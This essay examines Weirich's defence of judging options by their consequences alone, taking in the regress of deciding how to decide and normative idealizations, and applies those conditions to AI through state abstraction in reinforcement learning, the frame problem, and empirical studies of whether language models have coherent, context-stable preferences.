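Weirich's health insurance example is particularly awkward for him. Suppose a policy costs 10 and pays 50 if the buyer falls ill, which has a probability of 0.1 whether or not she buys it. If money is worth the same to her in sickness and in health, the policy scores 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = −5, and she should not buy it. If money is worth three times as much to her when she is ill, it scores 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 120 = 3, and she should. The value of the policy's monetary consequences therefore depends on her health, which is not itself a consequence of buying the policy.

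Weirich handles such cases by describing the consequence more fully, as he did with the first king of Antarctica. Here the consequence would be what the money would do for her while she is ill. But, as Bradley points out, how health affects the value of income depends on how much help she could expect from friends and family, what the state and charities provide, and her state of mind. A full description would have to cover all of these. Redescription therefore protects the ranking proof by adding to the work of identifying consequences, which the model assumes takes no effort.

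### Deciding how to decide

One might reply that the agent should include the time and effort of identifying considerations in her decision, and look for more only when doing so is worthwhile. According to Morton, Weirich generally treats the time and effort of deciding this way in his 2004 book. This approach leads to a regress, which Thorstad illustrates with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, she can choose a method for choosing it, and before that, a way of selecting methods, and so on without end. Including each further choice makes the model more complete but less like any problem a person actually faces.

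Some theorists look for a limit to this sequence and use the solution there to determine what is rational at every lower level. Thorstad prefers to assess each level on its own. A sum to save is rational if no other sum has higher expected utility, and a method of choosing the sum is rational if no other method has higher expected utility, counting the time and effort it takes. People face only the first few levels because they can't choose deliberately at the higher ones. They also don't have to represent these problems in a complicated way. Thorstad cites work suggesting that people regulate their thinking largely by attending to feelings that arise as they deliberate.

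This stops the regress, since each problem can have a solution whether or not the agent has solved the ones above it. But Weirich's agent still has to work out what is relevant. Whether another ten minutes of thought is worthwhile depends on what she would discover, which she doesn't know yet. Her feeling that she has thought enough may be reliable in familiar situations but badly wrong in new ones.

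Morton has a related doubt about the earlier book, in which Weirich requires a rational decision to maximize utility after the agent has made a reasonable effort to correct her mistakes. The agent may not know which mistakes she can correct, or what correcting them would take. Morton suspects that Weirich would call such an agent incurably irrational, and remarks that she "looks a lot like you and me". He suggests there may be no rules for how limited agents should decide, just as few philosophers think there are rules for what people should believe. Principles for judging decisions could still be useful, as principles for weighing evidence are.

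### How a false model can give good guidance

Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, ask how a model that contains false statements about an agent can give her a reason to do anything. They distinguish normative idealizations, which she has reason to live up to, from descriptive ones, which are simply false of her. In expected utility theory, they count transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C) as normative. They count continuity, which requires implausibly fine-grained preferences, as a descriptive idealization that makes the mathematics easier.

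One account of how models give successful guidance compares them to arguments. For example, if a person ought to live healthily and cannot do so without regular exercise, she ought to exercise regularly. The conclusion depends on the factual premise being true, whereas a descriptive idealization is false. A defender can reply that the idealization is close enough to the truth. Beck and Jahn answer that this depends partly on whether the model gives the right verdicts, which is what its user wanted to find out.

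Weirich's principles concern what is rational for agents who meet certain conditions, so they can be true even if nobody meets them. But it is harder to apply them to someone who doesn't. In the case of partial evaluation, an agent can sometimes check that her ranking of the options is safe without already knowing how a full evaluation would rank them. Suppose one option beats another by 5 in causal utility, and she is confident that everything she has overlooked, including any complementarity, could change the difference by at most 2. The ranking is then safe. When John forgot his book, by contrast, the coarse model put exercise behind by only 1, and the missing book was worth 4. This test depends on the agent's estimate of how much difference her omissions could make, and she may be overconfident about that.

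Beck and Jahn favor a different account, on which a model extends judgments that people already have good reason to accept. If a model matches many judgments someone is sure of, she has some reason to accept what it implies about a case that puzzles her, because it fits the same pattern. Beck and Jahn regard this as fairly weak guidance. Their account suits Weirich's method reasonably well. Someone who is sure in simple cases that she should disregard what she can't change has some reason to do the same in a complicated one. But she needs firm judgments to start from, and preference reversals suggest that some of these depend on how the question is asked.

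Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues that useful falsehoods are normal in modeling and that models should be judged by their purpose. Scientists treat water as a continuous fluid to study waves and as a collection of particles to explain how a drop of ink spreads, and neither model is the true one. Roussos accepts that this makes normative conclusions drawn from models less direct and limits their scope. By this test, Weirich's assumption that agents identify considerations without time or effort is reasonable for finding out how much of an option's world they can leave unvalued, but it is a serious omission when advising a busy person, who may spend most of her time identifying considerations.

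### Inferring an agent's values from outside

The model assumes that an agent using it to guide her own choices knows what she wants. An observer trying to infer her desires from her choices cannot assume this. In his article on the compositionality of intrinsic utility, Weirich holds that such inference works for people only to the extent that their intrinsic desires are approximately compositional. Otherwise, learning how much a person values one combination of things may reveal little about how much she values another.

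In principle, an agent's choices can reveal a good deal about her desires. Weirich notes that a theorist can use her preferences among worlds to measure her intrinsic utilities if those preferences satisfy standard axioms and her basic preferences are independent of one another. He adds that this measurement does not define intrinsic utility. The agent's desires are distinct from the choices that reveal them, so an observer can get the desires wrong.

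In the version of John's case in which he is writing a book, an observer can easily misread him even though he chooses correctly. Suppose the observer knows that the effort of exercising has a disutility of 6 for John but does not know about the book. On seeing him exercise, the observer will conclude that he values health at more than 6, when he values it at only 5. The observer also learns nothing about how much John values wisdom, because his choice does not affect it, and so cannot predict what he would do if his wisdom were at stake.

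Constructed preferences make the task even harder. Someone who watched the students choose between jobs would infer that most of them valued a day off at less than $500, but someone who saw only the salaries they named would infer that most valued it at more than $500.

Deciding for another person involves both guidance and inference. Beck and Jahn describe a method that Bleichrodt and colleagues developed in 2001 to help medical professionals act in their clients' interests. Participants in an experiment compared treatments that were certain to give them some extra years of life with treatments that might either give them extra years or kill them at once. The researchers fitted a model of how people actually choose under risk to these answers, and from it derived an expected utility model of how each participant should have chosen. If the answers depended on the form of the question, as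 the students' answers did, the researchers would have to correct for this too before a doctor could treat the result as the patient's own values.

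## Whether the conditions hold for artificial agents

Weirich does not discuss AI in either of the articles where he argues for comparing consequences, so applying his argument to AI systems is an inference from his conditions. A designer might want to build an agent that evaluates only part of each option's world, and Weirich's defense supports this provided the agent has additive desires and can tell what its choices affect. The defense gives much less support to a forecaster who wants to predict an existing system by treating it as a utility maximizer, because only evidence about the system can show whether it meets those conditions.

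### Building the conditions in

A designer can make an agent's objective additive by writing it as a sum. Suppose a warehouse robot gets 10 points for each parcel it delivers and loses 1 for each minute it takes. When it chooses between two routes that both deliver the parcel, it can ignore the points for delivery and compare only the minutes.

This guarantees only that the shortcut matches the robot's objective. If two parcels belong to one order and the customer has no use for either alone, an objective that assigns a value of 10 to each is separable but wrong.

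Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, has its own theory of what an agent can safely ignore. In state abstraction, the program groups situations that call for the same choices and treats each group as a single situation. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action's optimal Q-value in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

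Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, describe a grid ten rows high and four columns wide, where a program can move left, right or up and earns a reward only at the top. The four cells in each row have the same Q-values, so the program can ignore its column and plan over 10 states instead of 40 without loss.

Real situations are rarely so alike. In the paper, which first appeared in 2016, Abel and colleagues therefore ask what a program loses by merging states that are merely similar. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. The program may merge two states only if, for every action, the optimal Q-values in the two states differ by at most ε. If it then follows the best policy for the simplified problem, its loss in the original problem, from any starting state, is at most

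2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. Merging distorts each Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because errors at successive steps add up. The action that looks best can then be worse than the best action by at most twice that amount, since the program may overrate the first and underrate the second. The program may repeat this mistake at every step, so summing the discounted losses gives the bound.

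Abel and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in their experiments, which makes the bound 800ε. No policy can earn more than 20 in total at that discount factor, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025. The losses in their simulations were often much smaller than the bound. As the program merged more states, it lost nothing on one test problem and almost nothing on another. In a taxi-driving task, however, performance fell once ε passed 0.025. They attribute the fall to the loss of information that the program needed to reach its goal at all.

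With ε = 0, the program loses nothing and ranks the actions correctly in every state, so the guarantee resembles Weirich's. With a larger ε, the program may misrank actions that are close in value. It still ranks two actions correctly if their Q-values in the simplified problem differ by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.4 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.95. Weirich's proof doesn't allow for such errors, but it shows that simplification preserves the exact differences between options.

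The two methods also leave out different information. When John decides whether to exercise, Weirich would let him ignore whether he is wise, because exercise is better by the same amount either way. A program that merged states with similar Q-values would treat the two cases separately, because both options are worth 8 more to him when he is wise.

Building a state abstraction can also take a lot of computation. Abel and colleagues built their test abstractions by first solving each problem completely, which was fine for a demonstration but saved no work. They also prove a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. A program can check this similarity without knowing the solution, but the bound is far weaker. For 100 states and γ = 0.95, it is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.000013. Abel returned to these results in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement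 Learning* (2022), which treats efficient decision-making and near-optimal behavior as separate requirements for a good abstraction.

### The frame problem

An agent that compares only consequences has to know what its choice would leave unchanged. This is hard for programs that reason from explicit rules, and in 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the difficulty of doing it efficiently the frame problem. A programmer may write a rule that painting a box makes it red, but nothing follows from that rule about whether the box stays where it is or the door stays open. With 50 actions and 200 facts, the programmer might need almost 10,000 further statements, nearly all about what an action does not affect.

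A common remedy is to have the program assume that every fact stays the same unless some rule implies a change. This removes most of the statements, but the rules still have to capture indirect effects. A robot that moves a tray also moves the cup on it, and may block a fire exit. To be sure that its choice leaves the exit clear, the robot has to consider the exit. If it has to consider everything it might affect, partial evaluation saves it much less effort.

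Weirich mentions the frame problem in a footnote to his book, and his 2018 model sets it aside by assuming that agents identify relevant considerations without effort. A designer can nearly meet this assumption in a board game or a small grid, where the program has a complete model of what each move changes. A household robot has no such model. It could use a language model's broad knowledge of what usually affects what, but the resulting predictions might be wrong, so the proof would no longer guarantee the robot's ranking.

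### Coherent choices in language models

Forecasters cannot look up a trained system's desires, because nobody writes them down. Developers choose the system's training data and rewards, but it may not pursue what the rewards measured.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent values in 23 large language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, varying the order in which they appeared. They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

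P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives a probability of one half when the averages are equal and a probability closer to 1 the further x is ahead.

The formula predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

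This is good evidence of a consistent ordering within the experiment, but it does not show that the models have additive basic desires. The renter who prefers a central flat at one rent and a beach flat at another also has a consistent ordering, but still cannot ignore the rent. To test for separability, an experimenter could offer a choice between x with z and y with z, replace z with something else in both options, and see whether the choice changes. Mazeika and colleagues mainly compared single events and did not specify the rest of the world.

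One of their results counts against additivity across individual lives. To work out how a model would trade lives in one country against lives in another, they fitted curves of the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, and these often fitted very well. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds about 0.69a, while going from 100 to 110 adds about 0.095a, so ten more lives are worth about seven times as much in the first case. If we instead attribute to the model a single basic desire about the total number of lives, it could not value saving ten people without knowing how many others would be saved anyway, even if it had no influence over them.

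### Changes of context

According to Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, earlier researchers had checked that such preferences survive rewording, translation and added irrelevant text, but had rarely varied the task. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model compared every pair of the 50 outcomes 20 times in each context.

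The rankings from different contexts were broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

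The ratios need some care because they depend on where Trhlik and colleagues set zero, which is at "no change", and can become huge when a utility is close to zero. The changes in rank do not have these problems. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether a new context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in models choosing among investments with different expected returns and risks. The order of their preferences was fairly stable, but the strength was not, and this instability showed only when the models were nearly indifferent. This matters for Weirich's method because it adds up the values of parts, which requires the strength of preferences as well as their order. Suppose a system values three outcomes at 8, 4 and 3 in one context and at 5, 4 and 3 in another.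 The order is the same, but the first outcome is worth more than the other two together only in the first context.

A result for one model is also not a safe guide to another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term rewards and found that some shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed, while others barely moved. A model's capability may not be a reliable guide either. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in larger models, but in the study by Trhlik and colleagues the smallest model was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the two findings are compatible, since a capable model could be more consistent within each task and adapt more between tasks.

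### From stated preferences to behavior

Even stable preferences might not guide what a system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models that predicted new choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman promised the models that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the pieces in pairs without seeing these promises. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could vary the quality of their work.

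| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The appeals for effort show that the models could have written better, so an agent maximizing the fitted utilities should have done so for the outcomes it ranked high, unless the extra effort itself lowered its utility. The models may not have taken the promises seriously, although harmful promises did make their work worse. The result is compatible with the 60 percent figure from Mazeika and colleagues, because naming a painting to save is much like the choices from which researchers calculate utilities, whereas writing a better essay is not. Zhou and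 Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, which may behave differently.

Weirich's 2008 article *Utility maximization generalized* extends his principle to imperfectly rational agents with incomplete utilities. The extended principle could help someone judge the choices of artificial agents of this kind, but not predict them, because an agent can fall short of a standard that applies to it.

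### Where an agent's preferences are

Researchers with a formula that predicted every choice a system made might still not know what it preferred. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory of an approximately rational agent has a rival that fits the same behavior but divides the agent into different parts.

Aronowitz's example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner notices that the menu has Lanzhou noodles, which are similar to the Xi'an noodles but less tasty, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. On a "structural" model, the diner has fixed preferences but sees them only through noisy samples, so finding the Xi'an noodles clearly better than something else is a hint that they are good. On a "dispositional" model, the diner's preferences are the tendency to produce those samples, and there is no hidden ranking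 behind them. Aronowitz compares this to a board of evenly spaced pegs. Balls dropped through the pegs pile up in a bell curve, although no part of the board contains a description of the curve.

Both models use the same mathematics and yield the same choices, but they differ in how the diner is rational. In the structural model, the diner has consistent preferences but sometimes fails to act on them, while in the dispositional model, the diner always acts on preferences that do not form one consistent ranking.

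Aronowitz is writing about people, but the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models can be read in the same two ways. The average μ could be a value that the model has and expresses noisily, or a summary of how the model tends to choose. Weirich's basic desires fit the first reading better because he distinguishes desires from the choices that reveal them. On the second reading, a new context can change the preferences themselves, and therefore the complete ranking that partial evaluation has to match.

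Aronowitz thinks very consistent behavior favors the structural model and very erratic behavior favors the dispositional one, with people somewhere in between. Language models seem to be in between too. The 0.96 correlation favors fixed preferences, but the effects of context are partly systematic. When Trhlik and colleagues asked the same five models to compare countries, all five moved toward the Global South when writing video scripts and toward the Global North when they had no task. Repeating the questions in one context would average out random noise but would not remove a shift like that.

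Looking inside the models helps only a little. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple predictors on the models' internal activity, and in larger models the predictors recovered the utilities almost as well as the fitted formula did. Aronowitz accepts that an explicit, orderly ranking inside an agent would make the dispositional model needlessly complicated. But she argues that researchers first need an account of what makes something a representation of preferences, which they cannot get from decision theory or data alone. A predictor can also pick up information that a model never uses when it chooses. A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by testing a system in the setting where it will operate, since predicting similar choices there does not require knowing which reading is right.
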